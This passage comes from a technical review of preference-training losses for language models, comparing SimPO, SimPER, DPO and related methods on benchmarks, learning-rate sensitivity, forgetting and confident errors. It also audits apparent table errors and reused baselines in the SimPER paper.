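| SimPO, $8\times10^{-7}$ | 72.4 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
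| SimPO, $10^{-6}$ | 71.0 | 87.4 | 71.5 |

On Llama 3, two thirds of the improvement in chat came with almost no loss on GSM8K or MMLU. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose by 18.6 points, while GSM8K accuracy fell by 1.5 points and MMLU did not fall. Doubling the learning rate raised the win rate by another 9.1 points but lowered GSM8K by 19.6 points and MMLU by 7.4. A developer who chose the learning rate by AlpacaEval 2 alone would pick the most damaging setting, because that score does not reflect the damage.

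These results support the claim that a small learning rate can replace a KL penalty, but they also show that the safe range can be narrow. With the same data and loss, training preserved the model's abilities at one learning rate and damaged them at twice that rate. All three learning rates are small by the standards of supervised fine-tuning.

Gemma 2 showed no such trade-off. Its GSM8K accuracy never fell below its starting value, and its chat score hardly changed with the learning rate. Meng and colleagues suspect an underlying difference between the two models but do not identify it. A learning rate that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another.

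DPO's reference model does not reliably prevent forgetting either. On the same Llama 3 data, DPO lowered GSM8K accuracy from 68.7 to 54.5 per cent with five worked examples in the prompt, a slightly larger drop than SimPO's.

### Adding an SFT term to SimPO

An SFT term, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, acts more directly on the falling probability of chosen responses. When Meng and colleagues added one to SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct with the stronger labels, arithmetic improved and chat got worse. The table gives the fuller results. Its GSM8K figures come from the version with five worked examples, so they differ from those in the previous table:

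| | Before SimPO | SimPO | SimPO with SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 26.0 | 53.7 | 41.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 25.3 | 47.5 | 36.5 |
| GSM8K | 68.7 | 55.7 | 64.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.7 | 63.9 | 60.5 |
| ARC (school science) | 61.0 | 66.6 | 63.8 |

Adding the SFT term recovered 8.4 of the 13.0 points that SimPO had lost on GSM8K. It also erased 12.3 of the 27.7 points gained on AlpacaEval 2 and part of the gains on TruthfulQA and ARC. Most scores moved back towards those of the starting model, as expected if the term mainly reduces how far training moves the policy.

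In this setup, the chosen responses are the starting model's own samples, so raising their probability keeps the policy close to text it already tended to write. In the Base setup, other models wrote the chosen responses, so raising their probability could instead move the policy away from its starting point.

Lowering the learning rate appears to work better than adding the SFT term. SimPO at $5\times10^{-7}$ had a win rate of 44.6 per cent, compared with 41.4 per cent with the SFT term, and lost 1.5 points on GSM8K instead of 4.6. The two GSM8K tests use different prompts, so the GSM8K comparison is only approximate.

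A better-tuned SFT term might narrow the gap. As in RRHF, the SFT term sums log-probabilities over tokens while the rest of the loss averages them, so the SFT term can easily dominate. With $\lambda$ at 1 and SimPO's beta at 10, it would push up the log-probability of each token in a 200-token chosen response at least 20 times as hard as the SimPO loss does.

Meng and colleagues also mention earlier work that added an SFT term calibrated against the reference model to DPO. They say this largely prevented the drop in math performance. But such a term needs a reference model, which SimPO was designed to avoid.

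### SimPO and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Çağatan and Akgün offer SimPO a theoretical foundation similar to DPO's. They replace the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over responses:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

The best policy makes each response's probability proportional to $\exp(r/\alpha)$. With the same steps as in DPO's derivation, including the cancelled prompt term, the loss becomes

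$$-\log\sigma\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

This is the preference term of CPO, which also corresponds to DPO with a uniform reference model. Çağatan and Akgün then add length normalisation and the margin to reach SimPO, and they acknowledge that neither follows from the derivation. Length normalisation also conflicts with the derivation, because dividing $\alpha$ by the response length gives responses of different lengths different values of $\alpha$, so the prompt terms no longer cancel. The derivation explains why log-probability can serve as a reward, but it does not explain length normalisation, which mattered most in SimPO's ablations.

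An entropy bonus is a poor substitute for a KL penalty to a reference model. The KL penalty pulls the policy towards a model that writes fluent text, whereas the entropy bonus pulls it towards a uniform distribution over token strings, almost all of which are nonsense.

To see whether the objective works in practice, Çağatan and Akgün used it for online training, in which the policy generates new responses and a reward model scores them. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm simpler than PPO. One set of runs subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, while the other added a length-normalised entropy bonus:

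$$r_{\text{KL}}=r_\phi-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\qquad\qquad r_{\text{entropy}}=r_\phi-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score. GPT-4o-mini compared the results with human-written summaries. The entropy runs tried six values of beta from 0.01 to 0.5:

| Model size | Learning rate | Result with the entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
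| 1 billion | $10^{-6}$ | Overoptimised at every beta |
| 1 billion | $10^{-7}$ | Stable, better than the SFT model |
| 2.8 billion | $10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-8}$ | Overoptimised, no better than the SFT model |
| 6.9 billion | $10^{-6}$ | Overoptimised |
| 6.9 billion | $10^{-7}$ | Stable |

With the KL penalty, training at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ remained stable. Even in the stable runs with 1 billion parameters, removing the entropy bonus changed the results little. The lower learning rate prevented the collapse.

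The KL penalty grows when the policy starts to write text to which the reference model assigns low probability, which discourages further drift. The entropy bonus can reward drift, because it grows as the policy's own text becomes less predictable. With beta at 0.1, a fall in the average log-probability from -1 to -3 raises the bonus from 0.1 to 0.3. In the experiments, the bonus rose in runs that overoptimised and decayed in runs that stayed stable.

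To check other explanations, Çağatan and Akgün restricted each update of the 2.8-billion-parameter model much more tightly, but it still collapsed. They also reversed the sign of the bonus to reward predictable text, which stabilised the smallest model at $10^{-6}$ but not the 2.8-billion-parameter one. They ran each configuration only once, so the middle model's poor results may be partly due to chance.

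SimPO trains on fixed responses, so the online results do not transfer directly to it. The same researchers also ran SimPO on Pythia 1B with the summarisation data. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which works for DPO, every margin gamma from 0 to 2 led to overoptimisation and extreme falls in likelihood, and larger margins made it worse. At $2\times10^{-7}$, SimPO performed much better. These results suggest more directly than the online experiments do that removing the reference model narrows the range of safe learning rates, but they come from one small model and one task.

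They also tracked the reference model's log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses during DPO training, and found that its batch averages stayed within a fairly narrow range. They infer that a constant gamma can partly replace the reference model in offline training, but batch averages can hide large differences between individual pairs.

### Confident errors after training

Drift can also affect how confident a model is in its wrong answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 22,267 factual questions, measuring confidence by the inverse perplexity of the model's answer and counting wrong answers with a value of at least 0.95. These errors matter because a system that refers uncertain answers to a person would let them through.

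Five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters each made between 38 and 104 confident errors before post-training, and their instruction-tuned versions each made between 560 and 2,061. The instruction-tuned versions had been through several kinds of training, so the increase cannot be attributed to preference training alone.

Huang and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B with DPO for up to ten passes through the data, with and without a cap on the implicit reward gap:

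| Passes | DPO, accuracy | DPO, confident errors | Capped DPO, accuracy | Capped DPO, confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 47.6% | 1,591 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 2,045 | 47.5% | 1,610 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 47.6% | 1,559 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 47.6% | 1,480 |

They attribute the rise to the logistic function in DPO's loss. Its gradient shrinks but never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. Their cap stops this at a gap of 3.8, or earlier when the reference model is uncertain. At 3.8, a pair's gradient weight is only about 2 per cent of its maximum, so the cap has little effect in one pass over the data but a large effect over many passes.

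SimPO also uses a logistic function. In the same study it reached 45.4 per cent accuracy with 1,687 confident errors, which Huang and colleagues take as confirmation that the reference model has a stabilising role. The results support this only to a limited extent. SimPO was 2.2 points less accurate than the one-pass DPO run in the table but made only 57 more confident errors. DPO made far more of them after five passes, despite its reference model. The amount of training seems to matter at least as much as whether the loss contains a reference model.

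A cutoff doesn't require a reference model, so RePO might similarly limit confident errors. SimPER has no margin at which to stop, so testing it would help show whether confident errors are more common without a cutoff.

### Keeping the reference model for some pairs

Developers can also keep the reference model but ignore it where it is likely to mislead. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, propose this in a method they call HyPO. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the policy's log-probability for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ the same gap for the reference model. HyPO changes one term of the DPO loss:

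$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_\theta-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

If the reference model favours the chosen response, the loss is the same as DPO's. If it favours the rejected one, HyPO treats its gap as zero. The next table shows the resulting gradient weights for two pairs, with beta at 1:

| Policy's gap | Reference model's gap | DPO | No reference model | HyPO |
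|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | -3 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

In the first pair, the policy still ranks the responses wrongly, but DPO has nearly stopped training on them, while HyPO continues. In the second, the policy ranks the responses correctly but by a smaller margin than the reference model did. DPO and HyPO both push the policy to restore that margin, while a loss without a reference model trains on the pair only weakly.

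A better reference model does not remove the problem in the first row. Yuan and colleagues used a Llama 3 model already trained with SimPO as the reference, and it still favoured the rejected response in about 45 per cent of UltraFeedback pairs.

Length may explain some of those cases, because HyPO computes its gaps from summed log-probabilities. In the earlier example with responses of 100 and 50 tokens, the reference model's gap is -40, even though the chosen response has the higher average log-probability. HyPO would set this gap to zero and train on the pair as CPO does, with the same bias towards longer text.

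Yuan and colleagues report that HyPO improved on DPO by a relative average of 41.2 per cent on chat benchmarks, a gain that would raise a win rate of 15 per cent to about 21 per cent. This shows that ignoring the reference model on some pairs can improve chat quality, but not that HyPO limits drift better. HyPO's loss is never lower than DPO's for the same policy, and on the pairs where the two losses differ, HyPO pushes the policy further from the reference model. HyPO also needs the same extra forward pass as DPO.

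Other methods change the reference model instead of the loss. Trust-region DPO updates it during training to keep it close to the policy, while Pre-DPO uses it mainly to give some training pairs more weight than others.

The choice of reference model may matter less than these methods suggest. In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using length-normalised DPO and seven reference models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used 5,000 pairs at a time from UltraFeedback and from SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. Used alone, six of the seven reference models gave better results than any mixture of all seven, except for one mixture on UltraFeedback. Results differed little between the single reference models.

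Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the preference data provide most of the training signal and that the reference model mainly serves as a check on grammatical coherence. They compare the reference model to the penalty in ridge regression, which pulls coefficients toward zero to keep them from becoming extreme, even though no one believes zero is their right value.

However, they measured how often the policies ranked held-out pairs correctly and did not score the text the policies generated. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, ranking accuracy kept rising as gamma increased, even after the quality of the answers had begun to fall. Testing whether the reference model keeps text coherent would require examining generated text and including runs without a reference model.

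## Benchmark results reported by the methods' authors

Most of the published evidence for SimPO and SimPER comes from one experimental design, which Meng and colleagues set up in 2024 and Xiao and colleagues adopted. Both groups trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback prompts in the Base and Instruct setups. In the Instruct setup, a reward model called PairRM ranks the responses. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and none has more than 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger or newer ones.

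### Win rates on AlpacaEval 2

These are the length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, in per cent:

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| SimPER | 22.4 | 37.8 | 25.2 | 48.5 |

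SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points, and SimPER beat SimPO by 0.9 to 5.7. ORPO, RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO all scored below DPO in all four settings, so dropping the reference model does not raise win rates by itself. SimPO beat the best alternative in each setting by 3.6 to 4.8 points. That alternative was usually R-DPO, which keeps the reference model and adds a length penalty to DPO.

Meng and colleagues give standard deviations only for the raw win rates. The next table shows them in brackets:

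| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 12.2 (1.0) | 24.9 (1.3) | 10.6 (0.9) | 27.4 (1.3) |
| DPO | 12.5 (1.0) | 24.9 (1.3) | 15.5 (1.1) | 37.9 (1.4) |
| SimPO | 20.8 (1.2) | 34.8 (1.4) | 20.3 (1.2) | 40.5 (1.4) |
| SimPER | 21.3 | 39.5 | 22.9 | 45.7 |

If SimPER's scores are as uncertain as SimPO's and the errors are independent, the difference between the two methods' scores has a standard deviation of 1.7 to 2.0 points. SimPER's lead of 0.5 points on Mistral-Base is then indistinguishable from noise, and its lead of 2.6 on Llama-3-Base is weak evidence of a real difference. Its leads of 4.7 and 5.2 on the Instruct models are more than twice the standard deviation. SimPO's lead over DPO is much larger than the noise in three settings, but on Llama-3-Instruct it is only 2.6 points.

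These estimates are rough. The differences are probably a little more precise than estimated, because all the models answer the same 805 instructions. But the standard deviations are about the size expected from sampling 805 instructions, so they probably leave out the variation between training runs.

Tuning adds another source of error, because both groups report each loss's best result from a search, and a larger search has more chances of a lucky score. If all settings were equally good and scores varied between them with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the best of SimPO's 48 combinations would on average score about 0.8 points above the best of DPO's 12, and the best of SimPER's four would score about 0.8 below DPO's best. Luck could therefore explain a small part of SimPO's lead over DPO, but it would lower SimPER's score relative to DPO's.

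SimPO's gains also appear in the length-controlled win rates, so they do not come mainly from longer answers. On Mistral-Instruct, SimPO's length-controlled win rate is lower than its raw one, at 32.1 against 34.8 per cent, although Meng and colleagues say it is consistently higher. SimPER's length-controlled rate is also lower than its raw one there. Length-controlled win rates do not establish how long the answers are, because the adjustment removes the estimated effect of length, so they do not support Xiao and colleagues' inference that SimPER's answers are not much longer.

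### Other tests of chat quality

Arena-Hard gives a less uniform picture. The table shows win rates in per cent, without length control:

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 7.0 | 20.8 | 10.8 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 10.4 | 16.3 | 15.9 | 32.6 |
| SimPO | 16.6 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 33.8 |

SimPO clearly leads on both Base models. On Llama-3-Instruct, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 32.0 to 35.9 and DPO's from 30.3 to 34.8, so the two mostly overlap. On Mistral-Instruct, ORPO nearly matches SimPO and CPO beats it with 22.6 per cent, perhaps because CPO's answers are much longer. Xiao and colleagues did not test SimPER on Arena-Hard.

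On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO and SimPO score the same in all four settings. SimPER scores 0.2 points higher than both in three settings and matches them in the fourth, Llama-3-Base. These differences are too small to mean much.

Xiao and colleagues also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 preferred SimPER's answers to the dataset's chosen responses about 60 per cent of the time, a higher win rate than SimPO, DPO or IPO achieved. The researchers present this as evidence about safety, but they asked GPT-4 which response was "more helpful and harmless", so more helpful answers could have raised the win rate without any gain in safety.

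The printed examples suggest that presentation accounts for some of the improvement in chat. When asked how to tell whether someone is interested in a conversation, Mistral-Base trained with DPO wrote a flat list of six points, while the SimPO version grouped its advice under three headings, which Meng and colleagues consider an advantage. In another example, GPT-4 Turbo preferred SimPER's recipe for snails to SimPO's, and Xiao and colleagues attribute this to its better structure. SimPER's recipe is longer and lists the equipment separately, but it omits the step of putting the snails into the shells, which SimPO's recipe includes.

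### Better preference labels and Gemma 2

The choice of preference data can matter more than the choice of loss. For the stronger Llama-3-Instruct labels, Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with a reward model called ArmoRM and retrained every loss. The table compares the results, all in per cent:

| | Length-controlled, PairRM labels | Length-controlled, ArmoRM labels | Raw, ArmoRM labels | Arena-Hard, ArmoRM labels |
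|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 28.5 | 38.1 | 33.8 | 28.2 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 46.8 | 42.4 | 36.6 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | 47.5 | 35.2 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | 47.5 | 36.5 |

Replacing the PairRM labels with the better ArmoRM labels raised the length-controlled win rate by 7.9 points for DPO and 9.0 for SimPO. Switching from DPO to SimPO on the PairRM labels raised it by only 4.4 points. DPO with ArmoRM labels scored 48.2 per cent, about the same as SimPER with PairRM labels (48.5 per cent). Xiao and colleagues did not train SimPER on the ArmoRM labels, so it is unclear whether it would still lead if all the methods used them.

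DPO now equals SimPO on the raw win rate, and the gap on Arena-Hard is 1.3 points. SimPO still leads by 5.5 points on the length-controlled measure because DPO's answers are 13 per cent longer. SimPO's advantage in this experiment is therefore that it reaches the same raw win rate with shorter answers. Meng and colleagues conclude that a strong starting model and good preference data reduce the differences between losses.

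Their best model started from Gemma-2-9B-it, Google's instruction-tuned model with 9 billion parameters, and also used ArmoRM labels:

| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 51.1 | 40.8 | 87.4 |
| DPO | 67.8 | 58.9 | 88.5 |
| SimPO | 72.4 | 59.1 | 88.0 |

SimPO again leads on AlpacaEval 2, by 4.6 points, but the two losses score almost the same on Arena-Hard. Both raised the starting model's scores by far more than the difference between their results.

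This model had a length-controlled win rate of 72.4 per cent on the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard, above much larger models such as the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo (55.0 per cent) and Claude 3 Opus (40.5 per cent). To find out whether people agreed with the automatic judges, Meng and colleagues submitted the model to Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. In September 2024 it ranked 25th overall and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while the original Gemma model ranked 36th overall.

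The votes confirm that training improved the model, but it ranks much lower among its competitors in the voting than on AlpacaEval 2. The votes also don't show that SimPO was responsible for the improvement, because the researchers didn't submit the DPO version, and a DPO model trained on the same labels might have improved almost as much.

### Arithmetic and other tasks

Chat scores rose under every loss, but accuracy on GSM8K often fell. The next table combines both groups' results, in per cent. Each prompt included five worked examples before the question, so these results are not comparable with the Gemma 2 figures above, which come from a test without examples.

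| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.13 | 40.49 | 46.32 | 68.69 |
| RRHF | 4.78 | 37.76 | 44.28 | 66.11 |
| SLiC-HF | 33.74 | 39.65 | 48.82 | 66.57 |
| CPO | 33.06 | 38.74 | 46.93 | 67.40 |
| ORPO | 42.15 | 36.85 | 50.04 | 64.59 |
| DPO | 21.76 | 40.33 | 38.67 | 49.81 |
| IPO | 27.14 | 39.42 | 22.67 | 58.23 |
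| KTO | 38.51 | 38.82 | 38.97 | 57.01 |
| R-DPO | 18.12 | 37.00 | 39.27 | 43.90 |
| SimPO | 22.21 | 35.25 | 31.54 | 50.72 |
| SimPER | 33.02 | 40.11 | 51.02 | 68.61 |

SimPO lowered accuracy in all four settings, by 5 to 18 points. SimPER raised it by almost 5 points on both Base models and left it practically unchanged on both Instruct models. This is SimPER's clearest advantage over SimPO. On Llama-3-Instruct, SimPER leads by 17.9 points because it preserved the arithmetic ability the model already had. It is hard to tell how much of this advantage comes from the loss function, since the learning rate also strongly affected how much arithmetic ability SimPO's models lost.

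Xiao and colleagues leave ORPO and the starting models out of their task comparison. Adding ORPO changes the comparison most on Mistral-Base, where ORPO scores 9 points higher than SimPER. On Llama-3-Base, SimPER leads ORPO by 1 point, which is within the sampling error of about 1.5 points for a test of this size. On Llama-3-Instruct, SimPER scores higher than the other losses but does not improve on the starting model.

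An SFT term usually prevents large drops in accuracy on GSM8K. SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO all have one, and none lost more than about 4 points in any setting. RRHF also has one, but its accuracy on Mistral-Base fell to 4.8 per cent. ORPO lost about 4 points on each Instruct model, although Meng and colleagues single it out as the one method that avoids drops on GSM8K.

MMLU changed little under most losses, while ARC and TruthfulQA usually improved. SimPO raised Llama-3-Instruct's TruthfulQA score from 51.7 to 60.7 per cent, while SimPER raised it only to 55.7. On Mistral-Base, SimPO was the best loss for chat, but it averaged 59.3 per cent across the six general-ability tasks that Meng and colleagues tested, below ORPO's 62.8 and KTO's 63.4.

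For SimPER, Xiao and colleagues used ten tasks and ranked seven losses on each. SimPER had the best average rank in all four settings, from 1.3 on Llama-3-Base to 2.0 on Mistral-Base. But a rank gives a lead of 0.1 points as much credit as a lead of 19. Averaging the published scores, in per cent, shows the size of the differences:

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
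|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.7 | 41.9 | 42.4 | 45.5 |
| KTO | 39.3 | 43.3 | 42.8 | 45.0 |
| CPO | 36.9 | 42.9 | 43.5 | 46.1 |
| SimPO | 36.5 | 43.2 | 42.8 | 45.3 |
| SimPER | 39.1 | 44.1 | 46.4 | 47.5 |

SimPER leads on three models, while KTO is slightly ahead on Mistral-Base. Much of SimPER's advantage over SimPO comes from the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K. Without it, SimPER's lead over SimPO falls from 3.6 to 1.9 points on Llama-3-Base and from 2.1 to 0.4 on Llama-3-Instruct.

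### Checking SimPER's tables against SimPO's

SimPER's tables contain several errors and reused results. The most recent version of the paper, dated 20 February 2025, still has them.

The 56 AlpacaEval 2 win rates that Xiao and colleagues report for the starting models and six other losses are identical, to the decimal, to those that Meng and colleagues published. The models sample their answers at random, so new training runs would almost certainly have produced slightly different numbers. Xiao and colleagues write that they thoroughly tuned every baseline, but these scores look copied.

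An apparent mistake by Meng and colleagues supports this explanation. Their main results for Llama-3-Base give length-controlled win rates of 12.1 per cent for RRHF, 12.3 for SLiC-HF and 10.8 for CPO, but their appendix gives 10.8 for RRHF, 12.1 for SLiC-HF and 12.3 for CPO. The appendix is more plausible because it gives CPO the longest answers and a raw win rate above its length-controlled one, as on both Instruct models. SimPER's table has the same numbers for SLiC-HF and CPO as the main results, and independent runs would hardly have produced the same mix-up. All three losses score far below SimPER, so the mix-up does not affect its lead.

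Reusing the baselines matters more than the mix-up, because different groups trained the SimPER and SimPO models being compared, on different hardware and possibly with different software versions. Even a small systematic difference between the runs could add to SimPER's lead or hide part of it. Such a difference could easily explain the 0.9-point lead on Mistral-Base, but it would have to be unusually large to explain the 5.7-point lead on Mistral-Instruct.

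Another error affects the DPO scores for Mistral-Instruct. On four tasks, Xiao and colleagues list SimPO's values in the DPO row:

| | GSM8K | ARC | TruthfulQA | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, according to Meng and colleagues | 40.33 | 65.36 | 66.71 | 76.80 |
| SimPO, according to Meng and colleagues | 35.25 | 66.89 | 68.40 | 76.32 |
| DPO, according to Xiao and colleagues | 35.25 | 66.89 | 68.40 | 76.32 |
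| SimPER | 40.11 | 66.13 | 68.78 | 76.40 |

With the correct value, SimPER trails DPO by 0.2 points on GSM8K instead of leading by almost 5. On ARC, correcting the error puts SimPER ahead of DPO. The errors nearly cancel across the ten tasks. With the correct values, SimPER's average rank moves from 1.5 to 1.6 and DPO's from 3.8 to 3.7, and SimPER remains first.

Smaller errors have even less effect. SimPER has two different GSM8K scores for Mistral-Base, 33.02 and 31.92, but ranks fourth of the seven losses with either. The accompanying text mentions only CPO as beating it there, although KTO and SLiC-HF do too. SLiC-HF's Mistral-Base score on MUSR, a test of multistep reasoning, is 33.74, the same as its GSM8K score. The other losses score between 39.7 and 44.0 on MUSR, so this is probably a copying error as well.

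Some of the gains stated in the text of the SimPER paper are larger than those in its tables. Xiao and colleagues write that SimPER beat the best baseline on the two Llama 3 models by 4.9 to 5.2 points in AlpacaEval 2 win rate. In the table, its lead in raw win rate is 2.6 points on the Base model and 5.2 on the Instruct model, and its lead in length-controlled win rate is 3.2 and 3.8. On IFEval, an instruction-following test, they claim a lead over the best baseline of 1.48 to 4.2 points. The lead in the table is 1.5 to 3.2 points. The 4.2 figure is SimPER's lead over SimPO on Llama-3-Base, where CPO was the stronger baseline.

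The SimPER abstract claims a lead of up to 5.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, which matches the table. This is the length-controlled difference between SimPER and SimPO on Mistral-Instruct, and it depends on a reused SimPO score. Xiao and colleagues also trained their own SimPO models to compare likelihoods, so evaluating a tuned SimPO model from the same setup on AlpacaEval 2 would have been a fairer test.

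## Independent comparisons and use in released models

The best-known results for SimPO and SimPER come from the researchers who designed them. Other groups have since trained SimPO and ORPO alongside DPO, using their own software and hyperparameter searches. They mostly find SimPO at least as good as DPO in chat, but the gap depends on how well they tuned DPO. Their comparisons don't include SimPER.

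### New runs on the original models

To test HyPO, Yuan and colleagues trained DPO, SimPO and several other losses on the four models that Meng and colleagues had used. They have a stake in HyPO, but not in whether SimPO beats DPO. For each loss they searched two learning rates and two values of beta, so SimPO lost the advantage of a larger search. The table compares their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, with the original ones:

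| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, original | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| DPO, new run | 22.6 | 35.1 | 24.3 | 40.9 |
| SimPO, original | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| SimPO, new run | 27.3 | 38.4 | 30.7 | 46.0 |
| SimPER, original | 22.4 | 37.8 | 25.2 | 48.5 |

SimPO beat DPO by 3.3 to 6.4 points in the new runs, compared with 3.8 to 6.4 in the original ones. Its lead on this benchmark therefore doesn't depend on one group's software or on a larger hyperparameter search.

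The scores changed more than the gaps between the two losses. In three of the four settings, both losses scored roughly 6 to 9 points higher than before, with the same judge and nearly the same recipe. Yuan and colleagues generated the answers with newer software, and even their lower learning rate was above the one Meng and colleagues chose for Mistral-Base. Better training cannot fully explain the changes, because the Mistral-Base scores on Arena-Hard fell from 10.4 to 7.9 per cent for DPO and from 16.6 to 11.2 per cent for SimPO.

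This matters for SimPER because its published lead over SimPO was calculated using reused SimPO scores. The new SimPO runs score higher than the published SimPER models in three settings, by 4.9 points on Mistral-Base, 0.6 on Mistral-Instruct and 5.5 on Llama-3-Base. This doesn't show that SimPO is better, since a new SimPER run might have gained as much, but differences between laboratories can evidently be larger than SimPER's lead.

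The RMiPO paper from April 2026 also lists SimPER scores for these four models. All four match those of Xiao and colleagues to the decimal, so they almost certainly come from the same runs and are not a replication.

Yuan and colleagues also compared DPO and SimPO on a second preference dataset, HelpSteer2, and on two other models. The scores are again in per cent, with DPO first in each cell and SimPO second:

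| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 data | 16.2 / 18.6 | 14.3 / 16.0 | 4.5 / 7.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, 12B | 50.4 / 52.1 | 49.2 / 46.4 | 35.5 / 33.9 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7B | 27.9 / 33.7 | 22.4 / 22.2 | 28.8 / 33.8 |

On Mistral-Nemo, the largest model, DPO scores higher on both measures that ignore length and SimPO scores higher on the one that adjusts for it, so DPO's answers were probably longer. Meng and colleagues saw something similar with their stronger preference labels, where SimPO matched DPO's raw win rate with shorter answers. On Qwen, SimPO also leads clearly on Arena-Hard, which ignores length, so shorter answers can't account for its advantage in every case.

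### A wider search for DPO's beta

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) searched DPO's hyperparameters more thoroughly in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They compared eight losses on Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B using UltraFeedback, which took about 651 GPU-days. For most losses, they tried at least six values of beta and three or four learning rates. The comparison did not include trust-region DPO, which some of the researchers had developed earlier.

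DPO's best beta was 0.003 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.005 on Mistral. Meng and colleagues had tried only values of 0.01 and above, as had Yuan and colleagues. For a 200-token response, a DPO beta of 0.003 scales each token's term as much as a SimPO beta of 0.6, which is close to the 1.0 that worked best for SimPO on the same model. The earlier comparisons may therefore have tested DPO with too large a beta.

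The Arena-Hard scores on Llama 3.1 8B fit this explanation. SimPO scored 21.5 per cent and DPO 19.0, a gap of 2.5 points. On the closely related Llama-3-Base, the gap was 7.5 points in the original experiments and 7.1 in the new runs by Yuan and colleagues. But DPO's smaller beta is not the only difference between these studies. Gorbatovski and colleagues also put SimPO at a disadvantage on Llama 3.1 8B by trying only one learning rate for it and keeping gamma at half of beta.

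They conclude that, after tuning, all the methods perform similarly to DPO or worse. Their own scores are slightly more favorable to losses without a reference model than this conclusion suggests. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, SimPO and a modified ORPO scored higher than DPO on Arena-Hard, although the confidence intervals overlap. With Mistral, SimPO had the highest score on Arena-Hard, while IPO, which uses a reference model, had the highest on AlpacaEval 2.

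The losses differed little on the easiest task, summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4o preferred Llama 3.2 3B's summaries to the reference summaries 91.2 per cent of the time after DPO and 91.6 per cent after SimPO. Seven of the eight losses scored between 90 and 93 per cent on a test of 500 posts, where the sampling error is more than one percentage point.

### Why ORPO scored poorly

ORPO had trailed DPO in nearly every chat comparison by Meng and colleagues. Gorbatovski and colleagues traced most of this to its SFT term, by training Llama 3.1 8B in four ways:

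| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO as published, on the pretrained model | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then ORPO as published | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

ORPO gained about 10 points on AlpacaEval 2 and reached DPO's level when it was trained with a separate SFT stage and no SFT term in the loss. Adding the separate stage but keeping the term did not help. SimPO and length-normalised DPO also had lower chat scores when researchers added an SFT term to their losses. The original ORPO's low scores are therefore weak evidence that dropping the reference model hurts performance, because the improved version doesn't have one either.

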